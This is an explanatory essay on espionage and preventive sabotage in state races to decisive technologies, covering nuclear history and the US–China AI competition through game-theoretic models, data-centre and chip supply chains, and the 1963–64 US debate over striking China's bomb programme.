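# Espionage and sabotage in races to a decisive technology

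## Races, decisive technologies and the facilities they depend on

A race to a decisive technology is a contest to be first to build a technology that would let the winner impose its will on rivals or stop them from ever catching up. In the simplest version, two states compete, and each runs a programme that depends on a handful of sites, such as a uranium enrichment plant, a chip factory or a large data centre. These sites are big, expensive and hard to hide, and a rival can damage them. The state that finishes first could stop the other from finishing by threatening its sites or wrecking them.

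That last possibility gives both states reasons to do more than work faster. The laggard, the side that looks likely to finish later, may try to copy the other's work or slow it down. The leader has less to copy, but it wants to know how much time it has, and it may want to slow its rival so that its lead is years rather than months. Either side can be wrong about whether it is ahead.

A key facility is a site without which a programme stalls. A bottleneck is a key facility or supplier that has no quick substitute. A bottleneck is shared when both rivals depend on it, so damaging it also hurts the attacker.

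### What "decisive" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, quotes his definition: a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". This definition is vague and sets a very high bar. Takahashi defines the term more precisely as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by the opponents. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an undated blog post by Pimpale, gives a definition that is easier to check, in which one actor has both the ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own.

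Under Pimpale's version, a treaty with harsh enough penalties would count even without conquest, if it left one group in charge of the only permitted project. This comes closest to what a racing state has reason to fear, being shut out. Pimpale also requires "political will", on the ground that a weapon nobody would ever use can hardly count, whereas Bostrom kept the ability to dominate separate from the willingness to do it. But the ability probably matters more to a laggard deciding whether to attack, because the laggard has to choose before it learns what the winner would be willing to do.

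An ordinary technical lead, unlike a decisive one, is temporary, because others buy, copy or reinvent the leader's better machines. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if advanced AI spread through economies as gradually as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could likely keep rough military parity with the leader.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why some people expect a lead in AI to grow into a decisive advantage instead of closing. They expect AI systems to do most of the work of AI research at some point. The pace of progress would then depend on how good a developer's best systems already are, so a developer with slightly better systems would also improve faster, and a small lead would grow. The leader would use that lead to develop new weapons and defences, some of which might disable a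 rival's means of retaliation. It would then use force, or the threat of force, to stop every other AI programme.

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, describes a gentler way to reach a similar outcome. A front-runner with a big enough lead might use the time to organise a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and so permanently prevent the launch of rival AI systems that it considers less desirable. Although a singleton could still reflect the wishes of many people, as Bostrom points out, it would close the race to laggards.

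Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive.

The American lead in atomic weapons early in the Cold War might have been decisive, but it became an ordinary lead because the United States did not use it in time. In the late 1940s only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and both sides knew that this would not last. Pimpale recounts that several hawks, including senior officers, argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it caught up. The idea never got past a strategy exercise, and once the Soviets had bombers and then long-range missiles, the chance of attacking without massive retaliation dwindled.

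### Spying and sabotage

Espionage means secretly obtaining a rival's information, which a state may want for two separate purposes. The first is to copy the rival's work, which narrows the gap between the two sides. Soviet spies, for example, passed on data from the American bomb project, and Soviet scientists used it to guide their own. The second is to watch the rival's progress, as when an agent inside a laboratory takes no designs and reports only that the first test is eight months away. Watching does not change the gap, but it can settle whether an attack looks urgent or pointless.

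Sabotage is deliberate damage to a rival's programme, by any means from tampering to bombing. It is covert when the attacker hides its role. No government has officially claimed Stuxnet, for example, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010. Sabotage can also be open, as when Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect sabotage of AI projects to range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

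Attacks also differ in timing. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered one in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. The textbook example is Israel's bombing of Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue over how imminent an Egyptian attack was.

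Writers often use "preventive" and "pre-emptive" interchangeably, and Pimpale uses both for the proposals of the late 1940s. The difference matters in a technology race because the attacks that such a race encourages are mostly preventive. A rival may have a motive to attack the leader simply because the leader is getting closer to the technology, even if the leader plans no attack. But preparations for a preventive attack can give the leader grounds for a pre-emptive one if the leader discovers them.

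### Payoffs and three games

Game theorists describe such situations with payoffs. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about, including lives, money, prestige and the risk of retaliation. W is the payoff from winning the race and L is the payoff from losing it. A player's expected payoff is the sum of each payoff times its probability, so a side with a 40% chance of winning expects 0.4W + 0.6L. W and L are far apart in a race to a decisive technology, but fairly close in a race for an ordinary lead, because the loser then gets the technology only a few years late.

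An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, because a driver who switched sides alone would risk a crash. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. For example, two states can both spend ruinous sums on weapons and wish they didn't, yet neither has a reason to stop alone.

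Three small games come up again and again in writing on arms races.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both race than if both hold back. The name comes from the example of two suspects, each of whom gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other.

In the **stag hunt**, two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. In a race with this structure, each side most prefers joint restraint but fears being the only one to hold back.

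In **chicken**, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but a collision is the worst result for both.

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken are more alike than their stories suggest. A prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if each side prefers joint restraint to racing alone, and it becomes chicken if each side would rather give way than have both sides race. An argument about which game two rivals are playing is therefore usually an argument about their payoffs, especially how bad it would be to lose.

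### The nuclear case and the AI case

Nuclear weapons programmes supply most of the historical evidence. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which has a raised share of the one uranium isotope that sustains a fast chain reaction. Making either material takes large industrial plants, which are therefore key facilities. Fear that others would build a bomb first drove the Manhattan Project, the American effort of the Second World War, which took 0.4% of US economic output according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Since then states have spied on nuclear programmes, sabotaged them, bombed them, and on many occasions decided to leave them alone, and historians can now compare what governments feared with what happened.

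The other case is the current competition between the United States and China over advanced AI. People who think the prize is decisive usually have in mind either superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across a wide variety of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces how the idea that a race was already under way took hold in Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has since declared that whoever wins AI wins.

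It is less clear whether China is in the same race. Rendall and colleagues do not think it yet looks determined to reach superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but has not become the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. The US and Chinese leaders also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

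The same CNAS report nevertheless advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. It also recommends rehearsing possible American action to block a Chinese AGI, including the timing and the methods. Espionage and sabotage are thus already part of public policy advice in the United States, the country most observers think is ahead.

A nuclear programme has a finish line that everyone recognises, a working bomb, but AI may not have one. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a discrete event nor an observable one. A state that wanted to attack before its rival finished would then struggle to know how long it had.

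### From lithography machines to model weights

The supply chain for advanced AI starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Chipmakers depend on extreme ultraviolet machines for the finest patterns, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. The chipmaker TSMC uses these machines to make most of the leading AI chips, mainly at factories in Taiwan. These chips also need specialised memory chips, which a few other companies make.

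The two rivals produce very different amounts of AI computing power. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. That figure could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

Companies then install the chips in data centres by the hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in operation. Colossus 2 in Memphis follows with about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

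The order changes when sites are ranked by computing power, because they run different chips. Another listing by Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first, with the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common unit), and the next four sites are all American too. That listing also gives Colossus 2 a power draw of 1,246 megawatts, about a third above the figure in the November ranking. The gap could come from a change at the site or from a revised estimate. All these numbers are estimates, which Epoch bases on satellite images, permits and other open sources.

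How concentrated is all this? It depends on what one counts.

| What Epoch AI counts | Share of the world's AI computing power |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together, end of 2025 | 71% (63% in early 2024) |
| 86 data centres in its database, September 2026 | about 44% |
| 13 large US data centres, at the database's launch | about 15% |

The first of these figures, from Epoch AI, shows that ownership is highly concentrated, and it is becoming more so. Location is less concentrated. More than half of the world's AI computing power is at sites outside the database of Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the source of the second figure. A country could lose the share held by the 13 sites that Epoch AI started with and still have an AI industry. No single data centre is a bottleneck for the United States in the way that ASML is for makers of advanced chips.

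Losing one data centre could still be a serious setback if it was running the crucial project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes such projects visible and open to sabotage, though they warn that this could change. The set of important sites is changing fast. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch has found nothing on this scale in China. It estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

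The chain ends with the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers over months, at enormous cost, and produces a file. Anyone who copies the file can use the model if they have enough chips to run it, and the original owner still has it too. Bombing the data centre would not destroy weights that the company had backed up elsewhere. A lithography machine is nearly the opposite, since it is very hard to steal and would take a long time to replace. Broadly, the further along the chain a target is, the more a rival gains by stealing it and the less by sabotaging it.

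## Why a side that fears being shut out may attack

A laggard that has found a way to damage the leader's data centre or enrichment plant still has to decide whether to attack. The attack will have drawbacks even if it works, and it may well fail. The laggard could instead accept losing the race, so its decision depends as much on how bad losing would be as on the attack's chance of success.

### The sabotage condition

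The laggard's payoff is W if it wins and L if it loses, and its rival wins with probability p. This assumes, for simplicity, that exactly one side wins, so the laggard wins with probability 1 − p. If it leaves its rival alone, its expected payoff is (1 − p)W + pL, which equals W − p(W − L).

If the laggard attacks, it succeeds with probability q, and success lowers the rival's chance of winning from p to p′. Failure leaves that chance at p. In both cases the laggard pays a cost c, which includes the retaliation it expects. On average the attack cuts the rival's chance of winning by q(p − p′), so it pays when

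**q(p − p′)(W − L) > c**

Suppose the attack has a 50% chance of success, and success would cut the rival's chance of winning from 70% to 40%. On average, the attack cuts that chance by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Suppose also that winning is worth 100 and the attack carries a loss of 12 on the same scale.

If the loser can still build the technology a few years later, losing might be worth 40. The gain from attacking is then 0.15 × 60 = 9, which is less than the cost, so the laggard does not attack. If the winner can disable the loser's key facilities, losing might be worth only 5. The gain then rises to 0.15 × 95 = 14.25, so the laggard attacks. With these numbers, the laggard breaks even when losing is worth 20.

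The odds and the cost of the attack are the same in both cases, which differ only in what happens to the side that comes second.

A laggard may also attack out of ambition. If losing is still worth 40 to it but winning is worth 125, the expected gain from attacking is 0.15 × 85 = 12.75, which is still enough for it to attack. An ambitious laggard and a frightened one can therefore behave identically, so a leader's reassurances may not prevent an attack.

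A side may also attack because it risks little by doing so. Karl Mueller, a political scientist writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that some ways of attacking AI targets would take very few resources, and that such an attack can tempt a state even when it will probably fail. If c is 1 and losing is worth 5, an attack is worthwhile once it cuts the rival's chance of winning by slightly more than one percentage point on average. But c includes the harm from retaliation, so it is low only if the attacker expects to stay hidden or expects the victim not to retaliate.

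### The leader's calculation

The same condition applies to the leader, with the laggard as the rival. The main difference is that p is smaller, so sabotage can reduce it by less. Suppose the laggard has a 30% chance of winning and successful sabotage would cut that to 10%. With an even chance of success and the same high stakes, the leader's expected gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 95 = 9.5, which is less than the cost of 12.

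Sabotage cannot push the rival's chance below zero, so the leader can gain at most qp(W − L). Against a laggard with a 10% chance, that maximum is 4.75. A leader with a comfortable lead therefore has little reason to attack before the finish, but it has more reason if the lead shrinks. A leader may also be better at sabotage than its rival. If its sabotage succeeds 70% of the time, the gain in the first example rises to 13.3, which makes the attack worthwhile.

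Once the leader has finished, it now compares sole possession with a world in which the laggard catches up. Mueller observes that preventive attack could appeal to a state that already has AGI and wants to keep its advantage. Suppose sole possession is worth 100 to the leader and sharing is worth 70. The laggard will catch up with probability 0.9, or 0.3 if sabotage succeeds, and sabotage again has an even chance of success. The leader's expected gain from attempting it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 30 = 9. If the leader would lose 12 by making the attempt, it leaves the laggard alone.

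But the new technology might itself protect the winner from retaliation. If that lowers the winner's penalty for attacking to 5, the winner attacks. The laggard can work this out before the race ends, which is a large part of why it might put a low value on losing. It can plan on finishing second if it expects the penalty to be 12, but if it expects 5, it should expect an attack, which would cut its chance of ever finishing from 90% to 60% on average.

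### Why the two sides do not simply bargain

The leader could try to prevent the attack by promising to leave the laggard's facilities alone after it wins. If the laggard believed this, losing would be worth 40 to it again, and it would have no reason to attack. The laggard would save the cost of the attack, and the leader would keep its data centre.

The political scientist James Fearon points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war costs both sides something, so some settlement must exist that both would prefer. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost each of them 10. War is worth 40 to each, so both would prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40. An expected gain is therefore not enough to explain why a state fought. A declining state's fear of a rising one is not enough either, because we must still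 explain why the rising state, which does not want a war while it is still weak, doesn't buy the other off.

Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why states fight instead of striking a bargain. The first is that states hide information about their strength and resolve, and have reasons to bluff about both. The second is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side that grows stronger cannot bind itself to keep it, as no authority above the states can punish a broken promise. He considers this the proper explanation of preventive war, which he thinks has been more common than pre-emptive war. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

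Two states cannot both be first to a decisive technology, and that might itself give them a reason to fight. Fearon allowed that an indivisible prize could in principle make war rational, though he doubted that this happens often. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisibility is never the real obstacle to a settlement, and that such cases are one more commitment problem. The two sides could draw lots, with odds that match their chances in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting, but whoever lost the draw could refuse to accept the result.

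### A worked case

Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. The discount factor is 0.9, meaning a benefit next period counts for 0.9 times as much as the same benefit now, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Either state can fight, which costs each side 1 and gives the winner the whole benefit from then on. The declining side would win a fight today with probability 0.5, but that chance will drop next period and stay lower. The rising side makes all the offers from next period on.

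Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.00 to the declining side.

If the declining side waits, the most it can get this period is the whole benefit, which is 1. After that, the rising side will offer just enough to prevent a fight, so the declining side will get whatever a fight would then be worth to it. If its chance of prevailing falls to 0.45, a fight next period is worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, or 3.15 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 3.15 = 4.15, and the declining side waits. If its chance falls to 0.2, a fight next period is worth only 1, or 0.90 today. Waiting is worth 1.90, and the declining side attacks. It attacks whenever its chance would fall below about 0.43.

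That attack leaves both sides worse off than a permanent even split, which would be worth 5 to each, compared with 4 from fighting. But once the rising side has an 80% chance of winning, it could cut the other's share to 0.1 per period, and the declining side would do no better by fighting. Even if the rising side sincerely promises an even split, both sides know it will later have an incentive to break that promise.

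The rising state makes the offers in Fearon's own model, while the declining side makes them in Powell's version of the preventive-war problem. Making the offers puts the declining side in a much better position, because it then has to leave the rising side only what that side could get by fighting. The table shows what the declining side gets in each case.

| Its chance of prevailing after the shift | Fight now | Wait, rising side makes the offers | Wait, declining side makes the offers |
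|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.00 | 4.15 | 5.95 |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 1.90 | 3.70 |

If the declining side has all the bargaining power, it tolerates a fall in its chance to about 0.23, rather than 0.43, without attacking, but it still attacks if its chance will fall to 0.2.

Powell's general condition is that bargaining must fail if the rising side would gain too much by waiting to fight, compared with the surplus from peace. That surplus is the total at stake minus what each side could secure by fighting today. The gain from waiting is what the rising side could secure by fighting next period, discounted, minus what it could secure by fighting today. Bargaining must fail if this gain is larger than the surplus. In the example, each side can secure 4 out of 10 today, so the surplus is 2. With an 80% chance of winning next period, the rising side could secure 7, which is worth 6.3 today. Its gain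 from waiting is therefore 2.3, which is more than the surplus, so the declining side fights.

A shift must be fast as well as large to provoke an attack. Suppose the declining side's chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in six steps of 0.05, one per period, and the rising side makes the offers throughout. No attack follows, because the rising side can make waiting as good as fighting at each step by handing over 85% of the benefit in the first period, 80% in the second and so on. If the fall is sudden, the rising side has to make up for it all at once, and it cannot hand over more than the whole benefit in any one period.

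### From the model to a technology race

A race to a decisive technology could produce this kind of sudden, large shift. The laggard may still be able to hurt the leader badly the day before the leader finishes, but may be unable to a few months later. The model probably overstates the temptation to attack in one respect. In the model, a fight settles matters for good, but sabotage may only delay the rival, which is worth less.

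In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the commitment problem to AI, asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They call the first difficulty the power shift problem. A promise made today has to hold in a future where other countries constrain the United States far less, and where penalties that look severe now may seem trivial. For instance, losing a large sum of money held as a guarantee would matter little to a state whose economy had multiplied because of AI.

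Their second difficulty, type shift, is that a state's goals may change, a possibility Fearon's account leaves out. In his model of the commitment problem, two states fight even though their goals never change and neither has any secrets. In practice, governments change, and people who gain a great deal of power may come to want different things. A rival that completely trusts the current president therefore still has to consider the next one.

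More information does not solve a commitment problem, and it can make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. As British leaders learned more, they became surer that they would rather fight him than satisfy him. A laggard with a clear view of its rival's progress might similarly come to prefer fighting if it saw that the rival was about to gain a permanent lead.

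Powell also describes a route to war that requires no shift in power. Guarding against a threat costs money every year, and a state may prefer one expensive attempt to remove it. If staying safe from a rival costs 0.2 per period, the total in the worked case is 2, so a state might spend anything less than that on an attack that was certain to end the threat. A laggard that had to match the leader's spending indefinitely to stay in the race would face the same choice.

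### Would losing really be so bad?

All of this depends on L being low. Thirty years after his paper on war, Fearon challenged that premise for AI in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He does not think an AI lead, even one that includes superintelligence, would let a country conquer or dictate to another that has a secure nuclear deterrent. A deterrent is secure if enough weapons would survive a first strike to destroy some of the attacker's cities.

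Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. The United States now has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it cannot safely invade and has not managed to make the regime give up its weapons. Fearon argues that a huge AI-driven economic boom would not change this. He suggests that a serious conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction than a wrestling match. The weaker side can keep bidding by raising the risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue may win.

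An AI leader could escape this situation only by destroying the rival's nuclear forces in one strike or by building a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A successful strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so he doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds. The defender could also add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or make some decisions by a private coin toss, which no computer could predict.

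A missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. He expects that if a shield became good enough, the other side would look for ways around it, such as smuggling small nuclear devices into the country. He thinks only something close to mind control could guarantee that all such attempts would fail.

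A secure deterrent raises both L and c in the sabotage condition. It raises L because a nuclear-armed loser keeps its territory and government, which makes losing less terrible. It also raises c, since attacking a nuclear-armed leader's data centres is more dangerous when the leader can respond with something much worse. If Fearon is right, the United States and China are nearer to the case where losing is worth 40 than to the case where it is worth 5, and neither has good reason to start a war over who finishes first.

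Fearon's argument is strongest against the fear of conquest and seems weaker against the fear of being shut out. He says that a nuclear state can resist coercion on matters vital to it, but a government might not risk nuclear war because someone had covertly ruined its largest data centre. If it wouldn't, a winner could keep the loser from ever finishing through a series of attacks, each too small to justify that risk. A laggard could also sabotage the leader in ways that stay below the nuclear threshold. The argument also doesn't apply to places that matter to the race but have no nuclear weapons of their own, most obviously Taiwan, with its chip factories.

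Fearon makes some exceptions. He says the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might take or hold disputed territory, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could help. He also accepts that one-sided superiority in cyber operations could greatly help ordinary military operations, at least for a while. And if AI weakened existing deterrents even slightly, states would rush to strengthen them, which would also be dangerous.

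### Reasons to fear an attack anyway

A government will act on what it believes L to be, and it may believe something much worse than Fearon does. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, worries about a state that thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Even with incomplete information, he argues, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming. (He calls this "preemptive" war, but by the definitions used here it is preventive.)

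Brundage suggests that the Cold War may be a poor guide because the superpowers had decades to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction, open channels between their militaries and get used to one another. He thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Rapid change of this sort makes bargaining fail in the worked case, and it also leaves a government less time to find out that its fears were wrong.

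Rivals may also overestimate how far the American government controls what American companies build. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power when they reacted to AlphaGo, the company's system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. A lagging side that reasons this way will see a commercial product launch as a decisive threat.

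In the first example, the laggard attacks if losing is worth less than 20. Suppose it does not know whether the winner would shut it out (L = 5) or let it finish later (L = 40). Then it attacks if it thinks the chance of being shut out is above about 57%. Patell and Guest list several doubts a rival might have, including whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage and whether the United States would want to use it that way. If the laggard gives each of these two a 70% chance, the combined chance is 49% and it holds off. At 80% each, the combined chance is 64% and it attacks. A modest change in beliefs can therefore determine whether it attacks, which is alarming when the evidence is this thin, but it also means that a leader may not need to offer complete reassurance.

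Rendall and colleagues consider the case for a preventive war over AI and give three reasons to doubt it. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. It is also hard to picture either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research.

Yet they do not rule out an attack. They point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war, and suggest that states might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think an attack would be especially likely if one side could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Even an unfounded fear of being struck first could make both sides quicker to attack.

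Rendall and colleagues also disagree with Fearon about how to reason under this much uncertainty. Fearon objects that if we allow superintelligence any power consistent with physics, there is no limit to the threats we can imagine, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all superintelligence research everywhere at once. He prefers to ask what even a very capable system could not do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

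The limits on computation and testing that Fearon describes are specific, and nobody has shown how to get around them, so they should count for more than a general claim that AGI could have unknown powers. But a government may decide to attack merely because it thinks he might be wrong. Mueller similarly argues that leaders' beliefs about progress towards AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress.

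Mueller also warns against assuming that China wants to stop the United States from reaching AGI first. Beijing might be content to learn from the Americans through espionage and then put the technology to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private laboratory. In either case they would value coming second fairly highly, and sabotage could be counterproductive, since it would slow the work they hoped to copy.

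### The United States and China's bomb, 1963–64

In the early 1960s the United States had a motive to attack China's nuclear programme and considered doing so, but decided against it. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. The United States knew that China was working on a nuclear weapon, and President Kennedy took the prospect very seriously. In July 1963 he instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. American military planners meanwhile studied options that included air attack.

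The case for attacking China's nuclear facilities looked weaker the more closely American officials examined it. Robert Johnson, a policy planner at the State Department, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much. China would have a small arsenal, the United States would keep an enormous lead, and Beijing would probably remain cautious. An attack might miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, and China could rebuild what it lost. An attack would also do the United States serious political harm, especially if it was unprovoked.

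In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers also preferred to let China test a bomb rather than start an unprovoked attack on their own. They left open joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest either. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

The United States was like a leader that has already finished the race and must decide whether to keep others out. On Robert Johnson's estimates, W − L was small, because a nuclear China was unwelcome but bearable. The expected effect of an attack was modest and c was high, so every term weighed against attacking and the condition was not met. The commitment problem remained unsolved, since China gave no binding promise about how it would use its weapons, but Washington did not need one because the expected shift in power was too small to be worth a war.

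A single case cannot show that leaders usually hold back, and holding back was easier in this case than it would be in a race to superintelligence. By 1964 American officials had lived with nuclear weapons for nearly twenty years and with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union for fifteen, so they had a decent basis for judging what a few Chinese bombs would mean. Nobody has such experience with superintelligence, so an official who argued today that coming second would be bearable would have much less evidence.

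The advisers who favored restraint in 1964 still expected to look closely at striking China's nuclear sites if the United States found itself fighting China for some other reason. An attack carries much less added risk once a war has begun. Mueller suggests that in a war over Taiwan, either side might similarly attack the other's AI industry, even if neither would have started a war over AI.

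## Sabotage as an alternative to working faster

The sabotage condition treats an attack as a single yes-or-no decision. In a long race, a state must also decide how to divide its money and skilled people between speeding up its own programme and slowing its rival's. Companies face the same choice. In the 1890s the owner of the National Cash Register Company paid some of his salesmen to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders.

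*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) surveys the economics of sabotage. Economists use "contest" for any situation in which players spend resources they cannot recover to try to win a prize. The survey's examples include promotions, patent races and war. "Effort" means the resources a player spends to improve its own performance.

### Two equal rivals

The labour economist Edward Lazear was one of the first to include sabotage in a model of this kind. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argues that when workers' pay depends on how they compare with each other, a smaller pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour.

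Each side's progress is its effort, minus the other side's sabotage, plus luck, and the side that makes more progress wins. If the first side chooses effort e₁ and sabotage s₁, and the second chooses e₂ and s₂, the first side's lead before luck is counted is (e₁ + s₁) − (e₂ + s₂). One more unit of sabotage therefore helps a side as much as one more unit of effort.

When the two sides are level, a unit of effort or a unit of sabotage raises the chance of winning by g, the probability density at zero of the difference between the two sides' luck. If g is 0.01, one unit adds one percentage point. When luck matters a lot, g is small, so neither effort nor sabotage achieves much.

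Effort costs e²/2 and sabotage costs hs²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before, and h measures how expensive sabotage is compared with effort. The next unit of effort costs about e and the next unit of sabotage about hs. Each gains g(W − L), so a side keeps spending until

**e = g(W − L)  and  s = g(W − L)/h**

With g = 0.01 and h = 2, if losing is bearable and W − L is 60, each side chooses effort of 0.60 and sabotage of 0.30. If the loser expects the winner to shut it out and W − L is 95, effort rises to 0.95 and sabotage to 0.475. Each side's chance of winning is still one half, because each side's extra effort and sabotage offset the other's.

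The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. When W − L is 95, a side that sabotages a rival who abstains gains 0.45 and spends 0.23, while the rival loses 0.45. If both sabotage, each spends 0.23 and gains nothing.

The stakes determine how much sabotage there is, but the mix of sabotage and effort depends only on h, which measures how expensive sabotage is. Sabotage cancels half of each side's effort when h is 2 and all of it when h is 1, in which case neither programme makes progress except by luck. Making sabotage more expensive therefore reduces sabotage without reducing effort, while narrowing the gap between winning and losing reduces both.

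Both sides also sabotage less when one is well ahead. Suppose luck follows a bell curve and one side has a head start that gives it an 84% chance of winning. Another unit of effort or sabotage is then less likely to change the result, so g falls to about 0.006. With W − L at 60, each side cuts its sabotage from 0.30 to about 0.18.

The leader and the laggard choose the same amount of sabotage here because the amounts are small, and a small amount shifts the odds equally for both. A big operation helps the laggard more. If it sets the rival back by as much as the whole head start, it raises the laggard's chance of winning from 16% to 50%, but the leader's only from 84% to 98%.

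### More than two rivals

In a race with many contestants, sabotaging one helps all the others. Suppose sabotage lowers one rival's chance of winning by 12 percentage points, which the remaining contestants share equally. The saboteur gains 12 points in a contest of two, 4 in a contest of four and 2 in a contest of seven, but bears the whole cost each time. If W − L is 95, those gains are worth 11.4, 3.8 and 1.9, so sabotage that costs 3 is worthwhile among two or four contestants but not among seven.

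Working faster improves a contestant's position against every rival at once, but sabotaging one rival also helps the remaining rivals. For this reason Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it is more likely when there are few contestants.

There is little evidence on whether people behave this way. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention one experiment, from 2008, in which the number of contestants made no difference. But it did not really test Konrad's argument, because sabotage hurt every opponent equally, so nobody could benefit from someone else's attack.

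The competition over advanced AI has two leading states but several leading companies, most of them American. If China damaged one American laboratory, much of that laboratory's chance of finishing first would pass to other American laboratories. A government that mainly cares which country wins would therefore gain little, and would do better to damage something that all the American laboratories depend on. An American attack on a Chinese programme might be less affected by this problem if China's effort were concentrated in fewer places.

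### Why the front-runner attracts attacks

Contestants who can choose a target usually gain most by attacking the strongest rival. Suppose three rivals have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that if one drops out, the other two divide its chance in proportion to their own. If the weakest knocks out the strongest, its chance doubles to 40%, but if it knocks out the middle one, its chance rises only to about 29%. The middle rival can also double its chance, to 60%, by knocking out the strongest, so both weaker rivals target the strongest.

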